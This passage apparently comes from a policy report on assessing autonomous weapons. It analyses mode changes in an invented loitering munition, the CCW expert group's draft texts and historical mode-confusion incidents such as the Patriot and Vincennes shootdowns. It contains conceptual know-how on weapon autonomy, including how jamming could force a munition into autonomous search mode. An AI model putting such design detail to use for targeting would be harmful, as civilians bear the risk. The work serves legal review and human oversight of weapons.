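In the same paragraph, the chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a category and it determines which objects in that category to strike, the weapon still falls within the description. For example, a crew that marks four tanks parked by a bridge has chosen a specific group, but a crew that enters "armoured vehicles" and draws a box on a map has not.

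The chair's approach covers more cases than a definition applied to each mode separately. The invented munition falls under paragraph 25 even when its crew fly it in remote mode from launch to strike. This seems sensible, since nobody can know at launch that the link will hold. It also does little harm to a crew who keep control throughout, because using an autonomous weapon does not by itself make a strike unlawful.

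It is harder to decide whether the munition is capable of searching if an army buys it with search mode turned off, and the chair's recorded remarks do not address this. The munition loses the capability if the manufacturer deletes the search software, but there is a good case that it keeps the capability if a technician can turn search mode back on with a laptop in five minutes. An assessor could reasonably treat a mode as absent only when restoring it would take a new version of the software, and would then assess that version separately.

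Press accounts of the adopted report fit the chair's understanding. A Greek article, InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), quotes the agreed description as covering one or more weapons that can work together to locate, select and strike a target without human intervention. The December 2025 draft also used "can". But a translated press quotation is weak evidence for exact wording, and the text changed late in the talks. In Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the head of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained that states had substantially diluted the text in the last hours. The precise terms are in the final report, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

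The description may change again. The report is not binding, and in November 2026 states gave the group two more years to develop an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

### Changes that the operator makes

A mode change is easiest to assess when an operator makes it deliberately, because the operator knows about it in advance and a commander can forbid it or have the switch locked.

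In automatic mode, Phalanx, an American close-in gun for ships, generally fires without waiting for approval, while in manual mode a crew member has to give the order. The crews of the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems also choose how much to leave to the software.

A crew can know which mode a weapon is in and still not foresee what it will hit. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi missile approached a group of American and British ships. The battleship USS Missouri released chaff, clouds of reflective strips that confuse a missile's radar. A Phalanx gun on the nearby frigate USS Jarrett was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Four of its rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody aboard was hurt. The mode change had not surprised anyone, but the crew had apparently not foreseen that the gun would fire at another ship's decoys.

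A simple transition table can therefore make a weapon seem less worrying than it is. Harpy, a loitering weapon made by Israel Aerospace Industries, has hardly any transitions. Its crew launch it towards an area, where it searches for radar signals and dives on a source that matches its stored list. No operator chooses which radar it attacks. Harpy is simpler than the invented munition but more autonomous, because it is in something like search mode from the start.

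Harop, a later weapon from the same company, has a camera and a data link as well. The manufacturer claims that an operator can choose the target and call off the dive, after which the weapon goes back to circling. According to some published descriptions, Harop also has a mode in which it homes in on radars by itself, as Harpy does. If so, it is autonomous in one mode and remotely operated in the other.

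The Harop's use in combat has not made this much clearer. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, Pakistan said it had brought down 25 Harops, while India said it had struck air defence radars in Pakistan. Neither claim shows which mode the weapons were in. A destroyed radar looks the same whether an operator picked it from a video or the weapon matched the radar's signal to a list. An outside investigator would need the weapon's logs or records of the data link to tell which mode was used.

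### Changes that a condition triggers

The invented munition's lost-link rule triggers a change of this kind. Other triggers include jamming, a timer, low battery and arrival at a certain place. The designers decide in advance what the weapon will do when each condition occurs. The crew may have no say in the change once the weapon is in the air.

Armed forces have a practical reason to want such rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that some believe autonomous weapons would allow operations where communications are poor or blocked by the enemy. A remotely controlled drone that loses its link is useless unless it can act by itself.

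How much the user can foresee depends on the trigger. With a timer, they know to the second when the mode will change, although they may not know where the weapon will be. With a lost link, they know what the weapon will do if the link drops but not when it will drop, although they might estimate how often. Suppose the link drops on 30 of every 100 flights of the invented munition, and on 10 of those 30 nobody has picked a target yet. One flight in ten then switches to search mode, even though every crew launched in remote mode and meant to stay in it.

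The average can be badly misleading, though, because jamming is not random. An enemy who knows the rule can choose when to turn the invented munition into an autonomous weapon by switching on a jammer. The enemy might wait until the munition is over a road full of civilian traffic, hoping it will strike something there and embarrass the army that launched it.

Designers also have to define what counts as a lost link. If one second without a signal is enough, the munition could change mode whenever it flies behind a block of flats. With a limit of 20 seconds, short gaps will not trigger a change, but a fast drone may travel more than half a kilometre before it changes mode. Designers must also decide what happens when the link comes back. The invented munition lets its operator take over, but an operator who has been watching a blank screen may need several seconds to work out where the munition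 is and what it is chasing.

Under the ICRC's reasoning about activation, the crew must assess search mode even if they launch the weapon in remote mode. Before launch, they have to be satisfied that a search would be lawful wherever the link might fail. If they can't be, they need to lock out the change to search mode or choose another weapon.

Designers can usually lock it out if they plan for it. The munition could instead turn back, climb to regain the signal, land or destroy itself, though with any of these the army may lose the munition or miss the target. The *Rolling text* (2025), an 18 December draft from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), recommends that states ensure they can deactivate such weapons in time, or build in a way for the weapons to deactivate or destroy themselves. Only the built-in method will work when the link is down.

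The US Department of Defense had already addressed lost links in its 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons. It required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform that lost communications not select and engage targets that an authorised person had not already selected. The invented munition's change to lock-on mode would meet this requirement, but its change to search mode would not. The 2012 rule did not ban search mode, but designers could not treat a weapon as semi-autonomous if a broken link could cause it to select and engage targets by itself.

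### Drones that finish an attack after jamming

Drones in Ukraine are the best-known real examples of such changes. The common design resembles the munition's lock-on mode. An operator flies the drone by video and marks a vehicle, and software then keeps the drone on course if jamming cuts the signal during the final approach. Auterion claimed in 2025 that the guidance computers it sells let such drones follow a moving target over the last kilometre despite jamming.

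Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. That would be a large military gain and would probably also mean fewer drones crashing in random places. But the figures cover only hits on the intended target, so an assessor cannot learn from them what the remaining 20–30 per cent of drones struck, if anything.

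Ukraine's security service described a more elaborate version after its attack on Russian airfields on 1 June 2025. It said that when some drones lost their signal, artificial intelligence flew them along a planned route, and their warheads detonated when they reached the designated target. If this is accurate, people had fixed the targets before launch, and losing the signal only shifted control of the flight from a pilot to software. Targets are much easier to designate in advance at an airfield with parked bombers than on a road.

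Other claims come closer to search mode. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. Wreckage can show that a drone carries a camera and a powerful computer, but not how often or how well it selects targets without a person. Ukraine is also describing an enemy's weapon, and may have reasons to exaggerate or understate its abilities.

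Reports from 2026 suggest growing use but give few details about modes. InfoCom's article cites media reports that Russia and Ukraine are testing fleets of autonomous drones. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) refers to growing reports that armed forces are already deploying autonomous weapons. In March 2026, however, the Congressional Research Service still described such weapons as not yet in widespread development. The sources may disagree partly because they define autonomous weapons differently. Ukraine has a great many if the term includes drones that finish an attack on a chosen vehicle, but far fewer confirmed cases if it covers only drones that choose the vehicle.

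### Changes to the mission parameters

A weapon can become much more dangerous while staying in the same mode. Suppose the designers changed the invented munition so that, if it found nothing after 20 minutes, it moved each edge of its search area outwards by one kilometre. The area would grow from four square kilometres to 16, but the crew's display would still show "search" and a list of the munition's modes would be the same. The crew might have checked the original area for civilians and know nothing about the other 12 square kilometres.

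Here the software makes the decision in flight. The crew can foresee the result if the rule is simple and has a fixed limit. In this example, they can check all 16 square kilometres before launch. They can't foresee it if the software calculates a new area from sensor data with no outer limit. Engineers can prevent such changes by storing the parameters where the search software can read but not alter them, or by requiring approval for each change, though approval won't work when the link is down.

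The GGE's December 2025 draft addressed this problem in one clause, which said that states should ensure that a system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. The draft did not define mission parameters, but the term presumably refers to the limits listed in the preceding clause, which covered target types, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements.

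The word "significantly" was a weak point. Some participants at a consultation in January 2026 were concerned about it, according to the *CCW Report* from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. An extra 50 metres on one side of the invented munition's search area would enlarge the area by less than three per cent, but those 50 metres could contain a clinic. A change should therefore be judged by whether it allows a strike that the user has not assessed, rather than by its size.

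The chair seems to have moved in this direction. According to the United Nations transcript, when he presented a revised draft on 3 September, he said that the text now used "material" because words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. He was discussing a paragraph that appears to be a later version of the same clause. Lawyers often call a change material if it could affect a decision, which would suit the clinic example better. But the chair did not define the word, and a government could still argue that 50 metres is immaterial.

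The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), published in August, urged states to keep the specific measures on human judgement and control in paragraph 36 of the draft, because these measures explained how to put the general requirement into practice.

Turkey put a narrower reading on record on the evening of 4 September. Its delegate said that paragraph 36D does not rule out autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human has already authorised. The delegate also said that the text's references to control and human judgement do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

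A munition with an authorised search area has to be able to fly around inside it, and nobody expects a person to approve every turn. It is less clear how much someone can authorise in advance. If a commander approves a rule that lets the invented munition enlarge its own search area, the munition arguably stays within authorised parameters when it does so. On this reading, the clause would forbid almost nothing if the authorisation were broad enough.

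The lost-link rule has the same problem. The December draft does not list mode among its limits, so it is unclear whether switching from remote to search mode modifies a mission parameter. Even if it does, Turkey could reply that the commander authorised both modes before launch. The clause may therefore not cover the riskiest change in the munition's table.

Turkey's reading is defensible if the commander has assessed what they are authorising. A commander who has checked all 16 square kilometres, and would accept the munition searching any of them, still has control when it moves into the larger area. But the authorisation is only formal if the commander ticked a box marked "extended search" without knowing how far the search extends.

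The adopted report probably contains some version of the clause, since Turkey referred to it as part of the agreed text only hours before the end. Human Rights Watch does not mention the clause in its summary of the outcome. It says that the final text affirms the need for human control and judgement but no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Neither source confirms whether the clause still includes the word "material" or still covers machine learning. An assessor who wants to rely on the clause would have to read the final wording, and even the December version only set out what states "should" do.

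### Learning after activation

The last kind of change can leave both the mode and the recorded parameters the same. The invented munition does not learn in flight, but a version of it could do so, return to base when it has not struck anything, and share what it learns with other munitions in the air. Its display would still show "search", its target type would still be "armoured vehicles" and its search area would be the same, but its neural network would now classify different pictures as armoured vehicles.

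To learn in the field, the network needs a signal of whether its classifications were correct, but no one is labelling its images during combat. The designers might use a substitute, such as a large second explosion after a strike, reasoning that armoured vehicles carry ammunition. If one munition mistakenly hits a fuel tanker and the tanker explodes, the software records a success, and the network adjusts its values so that similar vehicles score higher next time. If the munitions share the update, within minutes all of them become more likely to attack tankers.

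This change results from the learning method the designers chose and the examples the munitions happen to encounter, so nobody decides on it in the ordinary sense. The crew can't predict the result by reading a rule, as they can with the lost link, because it depends on those examples. They may not find out about the change until afterwards.

Preventing this change is technically simple. Developers can stop training before delivery and store the network's values in memory that the weapon cannot alter in flight. If the weapon returns from its mission, they can also compare the values from before and after. However, a weapon locked this way will not adapt when the enemy repaints its vehicles or covers them with branches.

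Armies can deal with this by updating the network between missions, so that people decide when to install the new version. The crew still needs to be told about the update. According to Reaching Critical Will, a few participants at the January 2026 consultation pointed out that AI systems are continuously updated and wanted such changes to lead to new training and technical support. It is for the legal reviewers to decide whether an update also calls for a fresh review.

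The December draft probably mentioned real-time machine learning to cover weapons that learn in the field, but its wording did not quite fit them. It restricted changes to mission parameters, and a manufacturer could argue that these have not changed because "armoured vehicles" is still the only permitted target type, whatever the network now recognises as an armoured vehicle. An assessor can avoid this argument by treating the target profile as a mission parameter too, and asking the manufacturer to show that nothing in the weapon can alter the profile after launch.

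## Checking that operators know which mode the weapon is in

A crew can have a complete table of their weapon's modes and triggers and still be wrong about which mode it is in. Mode confusion is an operator's false belief about which mode a system is in or what that mode will do. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) gives the example of a universal remote control. Someone presses the power button to switch on the DVD player, but the television goes off because the remote was still in TV mode.

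The textbook chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* attributes mode errors to the user and the machine together. The user loses track of the mode, and the machine responds differently to the same input in different modes. An assessor who reads "operator error" in an accident report should therefore ask what the display showed at the time.

### How the confusion develops

Suppose the operator of the invented munition is using remote mode to watch a road. A hill blocks the radio link before anyone has picked a target, and the software switches to search mode. The picture comes back 25 seconds later, but the munition will stay in search mode until the operator takes over. The only difference on the screen is one word in a corner, which has changed from REMOTE to SEARCH, and the operator may miss it while looking at the road.

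Suppose a bulldozer drives into view and the neural network classifies it as an armoured vehicle. The operator suspects that it is a bulldozer and zooms in to check. This is sensible in remote mode, because the munition strikes nothing without confirmation. If the munition is in search mode, the delay lets the strike go ahead, and the operator learns which mode it is in only when it dives.

Older devices did nothing until someone gave a command, so users could make a mode error only by acting. Sarter and Woods (1993) point out in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA, that automation which changes its own mode and then carries on alone allows a second kind of error, in which the operator fails to step in.

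### Airline pilots in a simulator

Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how well airline pilots kept track of modes in the Boeing 737-300. Its flight management system can fly the aircraft along a programmed route and gives pilots at least five ways to change altitude. Of the twenty pilots who took part, fourteen already flew the type for an airline and averaged about 1,000 hours in cockpits of this kind. The other six were finishing their training on it.

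Each pilot flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator. An instructor sat in the other seat and played air traffic control. The researchers had planned events that would expose gaps in the pilots' knowledge of the modes, and asked questions during quiet parts of the flight.

Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but the pilots did much worse with rare events. Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abort the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle is still pushing the engines towards take-off power, so if a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting it, the levers will move forward again. Only four pilots said they would disconnect it, and one of them thought this was just standard procedure and didn't know the reason. So at least ten of the 14 experienced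 pilots got this wrong.

Only five pilots knew when the go-around mode, used to abandon a landing, would become available. Three pilots knew all three ways to leave the automatic approach mode once it had captured the landing signals, and seven knew none. A pilot might have to leave that mode immediately to avoid another aircraft.

During the descent, Sarter and Woods cut off the simulated glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The glideslope indicator and guidance bars vanished from the display the pilots were looking at. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although the researchers did not time this precisely. People are evidently bad at noticing when something disappears, which is a problem for any weapon that signals a lost link by removing a symbol.

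This was a small study of one aircraft type more than 30 years ago, and some of its results come from asking pilots what they would do rather than watching them do it. In a real aborted take-off, a pilot might feel the levers moving forward and hold them back, as some participants argued afterwards. But these were professional pilots, and they were not under fire. One comment from the debriefing was "I never knew that I did not know this", so an assessor can't rely on asking crews whether they understand the modes.

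### The crash at Bangalore

A mode change that the pilot apparently did not expect contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. According to Sarter and Woods, the aircraft entered a mode called open descent, in which the engines idle and the aircraft maintains its speed by descending. In this mode, the automation also ignores any altitude limits the crew have programmed.

Pilots can select open descent themselves, but it also comes on if they enter a lower altitude when the aircraft is within 200 feet of the altitude they entered before. The pilot at Bangalore did this, probably without realising how close the aircraft was to the earlier altitude. If so, he had no reason to check the display for a new mode. The crew discovered the problem about ten seconds before impact, which was too late to recover because the engines were at idle.

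The account of what the pilot believed is partly inference. The sequence is still very similar to the bulldozer example, except that a normal command rather than a hill triggered the change.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes both incidents. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and later led the US Army's research into its crews' vigilance.

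Like the air defence battery described earlier, Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator authorises each shot, and an automatic mode, in which an operator can only veto a shot. The developers took the logic of automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where it is easier to mistake one flying object for another. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, the guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode. The Army changed its approach in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for people to carry out every step of an engagement.

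In the first shootdown, the software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), there were less than ten seconds to decide. Afterwards, commanders apparently wanted a second look before firing again, so batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire.

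This precaution contributed to the second shootdown. Radar interference created a false track, which the software classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode with a target already in the system, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor had no ballistic missile to hit, and its own seeker found the F/A-18 instead. The two shootdowns killed three aircrew.

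According to Hawley, the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot, under pressure, what would happen in that mode once a launcher was ready. Either mistake is mode confusion. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

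The Army board criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills", and Hawley describes a culture of "trusting the system without question". According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills they needed to track aircraft.

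A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. (The task force calls this equipment "Mode IV", which is a type of identification signal, not an operating mode.) Patriot batteries also received too little information from other radars and command posts. Their largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

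The same task force judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight clear successes and one probable one. But two of the 11 American engagements, or 18 per cent, hit allied aircraft. The rate is far lower when measured against sorties, at two shootdowns in 41,000, but the rate per engagement is more relevant to a commander deciding whether to let the system fire by itself.

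Hitting an allied warplane by mistake does not in itself violate IHL. But the interceptor was searching for a missile that didn't exist, and nothing in Hawley's account suggests that it would have avoided an airliner in the same place.

### What the Vincennes crew believed

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony.

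The tapes from the ship's Aegis system showed the airliner climbing, but the crew told their captain that it was descending towards the ship. The sailor who first reported the descent repeated the report several times, although his own screen would have shown the altitude going up. The officer responsible for air defence passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him.

The crew also thought the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. An operator had pointed the ship's identification equipment at the area around Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and Iranian fighters used, and received a reply with a military code. The equipment did not follow the airliner as it flew away unless the operator moved the setting by hand, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

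The crew came closest to mode confusion when the operator believed the equipment was querying one aircraft, but it was set to query a particular area. The senior officers who reviewed the investigation did not suggest that anyone was wrong about Aegis's operating mode, and the captain himself gave the order to fire.

The crew were under great stress. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats, one of its guns had jammed, and at one point it turned so sharply at 30 knots that it heeled over. Two Navy medical specialists suggested that "scenario fulfillment" might explain the false reports. Someone convinced that a fighter is attacking may reject readings that don't fit.

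The reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. General George Crist thought the last report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought altitude alone was unlikely to have settled the matter, because the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship and had not answered warnings. However, a less authoritative account, Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, says that another American ship, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft non-hostile seconds before the launch.

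The first official account also contained the crew's mistake. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe initially said the aircraft was diving, and that Fogarty later found it was climbing. Without the tapes, investigators would have had only the memories of people who sincerely believed they had seen a descent.

### How much of this was about mode

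One way to isolate the mode's role is to ask what would probably have happened if everyone had known which mode the weapon was in and what it would do in that mode.

Knowing the mode would probably not have changed the outcome for the Tornado. Hawley does not suggest that the crew were wrong about the mode. The aircraft had been misclassified, and the crew had only a few seconds to act after years of training to trust the system. Knowing the mode might have saved the F/A-18. A director who remembered that the batteries were in automatic mode could have left the launchers on standby or had the mode changed first, and someone might then have noticed that the track was false. But he might also have believed the missile was real and ordered the shot anyway. On the Vincennes, knowing the operating mode would have made no difference.

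Mode confusion was a direct cause of only one of the three military shootdowns, so critics who cite all three as evidence against weapons that change mode overstate their case. The other two are better evidence about how people supervise automation in general, and they support opposite conclusions about that.

The Patriot crews relied too heavily on the machine, and Hawley considers this automation bias a major factor in the shootdowns. Automation bias can lead people to stop monitoring a system or to follow its recommendations without checking them. But on the Vincennes, the officers trusted what a colleague said over the computer's altitude data, which were correct. Teaching that crew to be more sceptical of computers would not have helped, and might have made things worse. Crews need to know which outputs are dependable in which conditions, which is much harder to teach than general trust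 or suspicion.

These cases can't show how common automation bias is, because investigators reconstructed them after something had gone wrong. They leave out the many times a crew rightly overruled a machine or rightly accepted its advice.

### The seconds available

Even an alert operator needs time to notice and correct a failure. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) defines a system's damage potential as the harm it could do between the start of a failure and the moment a person corrects it. This depends on what the system does, where it operates and how long the correction takes. The correction time includes any delay in the radio link and the time the operator needs to realise that something is wrong and decide what to do.

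For the invented munition, an assessor can add up the time an operator needs to abort an attack. Suppose tests show that an operator takes three seconds to notice a change to search mode, five to work out which vehicle the munition is heading for and three to decide what to do. The abort command takes another second to work, for a total of 12 seconds. If the munition flies at 40 metres per second and starts its dive 320 metres from the vehicle, the dive lasts eight seconds. An operator who starts this process when the dive begins will be four seconds too late, even if the abort button works perfectly.

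The designers could make the munition circle for ten seconds and sound an alarm in the control station before it dives. That would give the operator 18 seconds, if the link was working, but it would also give a tank time to drive under trees.

The delay grows if one operator supervises several munitions. If a jammer interrupts the links to five of them and all five start searching, an operator who needs 12 seconds for each will reach the last one after 48 seconds and finish after a minute.

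Real crews have had similarly little time. In the Tornado case, the crew had less than ten seconds. The captain of the Vincennes learned of a possible threat about four minutes before he decided to fire, but he was busy with the gunboats for most of that time, and Crist estimated that he really had less than a minute to decide. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision. Some of the pilots in the simulator needed minutes to notice that a signal had gone. Like most people who watch an automated system for a living, they had no reason to expect an emergency. An American general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" in an email quoted by Hawley.

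The ICRC's conditions for supervision (awareness, time and a means to intervene) depend on each other, because an operator who has lost track of the situation must spend part of the available time regaining awareness.

### Displays, training and confirmation

People who think these problems are solvable usually propose better displays, better training or a rule that a person must confirm each strike. There is evidence that all of these help, but none has completely solved the problems.

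Some display faults are easy to remove. Sarter and Woods describe an airliner whose pilots entered vertical speed and descent angle through the same display, where 2,500 feet per minute looked almost identical to 2.5 degrees. A designer could separate the two. The large screen on the Vincennes could not display altitude in real time, and after the shootdown Crowe recommended looking for a way to make it show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. That would probably have helped, since the captain relied on the large screen and on what other people told him. But smaller screens already showed the correct altitude, so a better display would have worked only if someone had looked at it and believed it.

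Training and experience help most with routine tasks. In the simulator study, five of the six trainees forgot at least once to engage a mode after entering new flight data, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Experience helped much less with the aborted take-off, presumably because airline pilots rarely have to abort a take-off.

The Army changed its Patriot training after 2003. Crews practised handling incidents like the two shootdowns and learned to question the system's classifications. The Army also tried out a larger command post, because it no longer wanted two people in a van to run engagements. Hawley reports that friendly-fire incidents were still "all-too-frequent" in a test of the new software and command post that ended in 2006. The test crews had not reached their performance goals beforehand, so this wasn't a fair trial of good training. But ten years later, Hawley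 wrote that such incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Training had not become much longer, and the Army still moved people to other jobs before they were truly proficient.

Civil aviation has worked on the problem for longer, and its crews fly every week with no enemy trying to deceive them. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quoted an airline trade body's call for action against "commonly occurring" mode errors. Barshi, citing research from 1989 to 2024, writes that aviation still struggles with the supervisory role. After decades of effort, automation can still surprise pilots, though this does not mean that flying is unsafe.

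Required confirmation is the most promising of the three proposals for addressing mode confusion in particular, because the weapon does not fire until an operator approves. If the Patriot batteries had been in semi-automatic mode, the order to bring the launchers to ready would not have launched a missile. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control of major actions for similar reasons.

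But confirmation has to be part of the weapon's design. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders put the launchers on standby, which added a kind of confirmation step to automatic mode in the middle of a war. This gave a routine order a second meaning, which the director overlooked. Confirmation also depends on accurate information. The captain of the Vincennes approved a strike on an airliner because the information he had was wrong.

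Confirming each strike also takes time. After the second Patriot shootdown, the US Air Force required its own authorisation for every shot, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this was often impractical against ballistic missiles, but no more missiles came to test the rule. He accepts that a mass attack can call for automatic mode, because operators could be overwhelmed if they had to handle each missile. Nobody can confirm a strike by the invented munition while its link is down.

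### What an assessor should check

The assessor can begin at a desk by recording what the operator sees, hears or feels at each change in the transition table. A symbol that disappears should count as no warning. The assessor should also list what every order and button does in each mode, and look for any that mean "prepare" in one mode and "fire" in another. The designers can rename or block these before anyone tests the weapon.

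The remaining checks need a simulator and ordinary crews, some of them at the end of a long watch:

- Stop the exercise without warning and ask each operator which mode the weapon is in, what it will do if they do nothing, and what would make it change mode. Ask how sure they are as well, since an operator who is confidently wrong won't look at the display.
- Trigger mode changes that the crew do not expect, and measure the time until their intervention takes effect. Compare the slowest times, rather than the average, with the shortest time the weapon could leave them.
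- Include a false target, and a correct reading that a colleague contradicts over the radio. Crews should not know which exercise contains which problem.
- Repeat the timing test with as many weapons per operator as the army plans to use.

The weapon and its control station should also record the actual mode, the displayed mode and the operator's inputs, all timestamped against the same clock. After an incident, investigators could then tell whether the display was wrong, the operator missed what it showed, or the operator understood it and made a bad decision.

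If the crews fail, the army can lock out the mode, change the design, or train the crews further and test them again. It should not keep the mode and still count the operator as a safeguard. Hawley writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The same is true when a well-trained crew has eight seconds for a task that takes 12. In either case, the assessor should judge search mode as if nobody were watching, and ask whether the limits set before launch are enough to make every possible strike lawful.

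## Judging whether operators can understand the system

An operator who knows which mode a weapon is in may still not know what it will do in that mode. In the bulldozer example, an operator who notices the word SEARCH still has to guess whether the neural network will mistake a bulldozer for an armoured vehicle. How well the operator can guess depends partly on why the system is hard to understand. Opacity has several causes, which need different remedies.

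### Too many parts to follow

A program can be opaque even if people wrote every line of it. Suppose a weapon's decision to fire depends on 40 conditions, each either true or false, such as whether the radio link is up or whether the object is moving. The conditions can combine in about 1.1 trillion ways. A computer that checks a million combinations a second would check them all in 13 days, but with 60 conditions it would need more than 36,000 years.

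Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, treats the difficulty of understanding such a system as a practical limit. Someone could follow the code in principle, but it has too many connected functions for anyone to do so in practice.

The danger often comes from a combination of rules that nobody considered. Suppose one team writes a rule that the weapon should identify targets by size and heat alone when smoke blocks its camera. Another team writes a rule that a hot object of the right size is a military vehicle with its engine running. Both rules may have worked well in their own tests, but a burning lorry produces the smoke that triggers the first and the heat that satisfies the second, so the weapon may strike it. Anyone who read the two rules together could spot the problem, but perhaps nobody will do so in a program with thousands of rules.

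The ICRC similarly argued in its 2019 report that extra sensors and more complex processing make even rule-based software less predictable. This kind of opacity is the easiest to reduce. Engineers can remove features, prevent parts of the program from affecting each other, or use software tools that search for forbidden combinations.

### Rules that nobody wrote

Simplifying the code helps much less with a neural network, because the values produced by training determine its behaviour. Suppose the developers of the invented munition trained its network on 10,000 pictures, half showing armoured vehicles and half showing other traffic. Most of the armoured vehicles were on training grounds, where tracks had churned up the soil, and most of the other traffic was on paved roads. Churned soil then distinguishes the two groups almost as well as armour does. The network may learn to rely on the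 soil, a rule that nobody chose and that appears in no line of code, and may then classify a tractor in a ploughed field as an armoured vehicle.

Researchers found a real example in hospital records. According to the science magazine Nautilus, they were comparing computer methods for assessing pneumonia patients, and neural networks were right most often. Another method produced rules that people could read. One of these rules was to send home pneumonia patients who also had asthma, although asthma makes severe complications much more likely. In the records, these patients almost never developed severe complications, because the hospital sent them to intensive care and the treatment worked. A neural network could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

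Anyone who has a neural network can look at every number it computes. For this reason, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the technique, objected to the term "black box" in parliamentary testimony published by openparliament.ca and called the system "a complex box" instead. People design how the system learns, but working out what it has learned takes much more effort.

Wood classes such systems as opaque in principle. If Bengio is right, that may be too strong, since better tools could make the effort of understanding them manageable. The difference matters little to an assessor today. Even if the manufacturer keeps nothing secret and hands over a file with millions of numbers, the assessor still doesn't know about the soil.

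### Behaviour that arises between machines

A swarm is a group of machines that coordinate by reacting to one another, often without a central controller. Even when each machine is simple and well understood, the group can do things no one planned.

In 1987 the computer scientist Craig Reynolds simulated a flock of birds with three rules. Each bird keeps a minimum distance from its neighbours, matches their average speed and direction, and moves towards the middle of the nearby group. Birds that start scattered soon gather and turn together like a real flock. The flock forms because each bird reacts to neighbours that are also reacting to it, although no rule describes a flock or its shape.

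Decisions to strike can spread in a similar way. Suppose an army buys a version of the invented munition that flies in groups of five. Each munition scores every object it detects from 0 to 1, and dives at an object if its score reaches 0.8. The designers add a rule that raises an object's score by 0.1 for each munition already diving at that object, because several cameras are usually more reliable than one.

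The group then flies over a combine harvester. The first munition scores it at 0.8 and dives. The second scores it at 0.7, adds 0.1 for the first, and dives as well. The third starts at 0.6 and adds 0.2, the fourth starts at 0.5 and adds 0.3, and the fifth starts at 0.4 and adds 0.4. All five hit the harvester, although four of them would not have attacked it based on their own scores alone.

If the second munition had scored the harvester at 0.65, its total would have been 0.75 and it would not have dived. Nor would the three after it. A slightly different camera angle on one munition therefore decides whether one warhead or five hit the harvester. (The sociologist Mark Granovetter published much the same arithmetic for riots in 1978, with people who join in once enough others have.)

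The army would never discover this by testing a single munition. It would have to simulate or fly the whole group many times with slightly different scores. It could also limit the number of munitions that may strike one object, or let them share positions but not scores. The ICRC said that complexity increases immensely when several robots interact, which seems fair even for this group of five with two rules.

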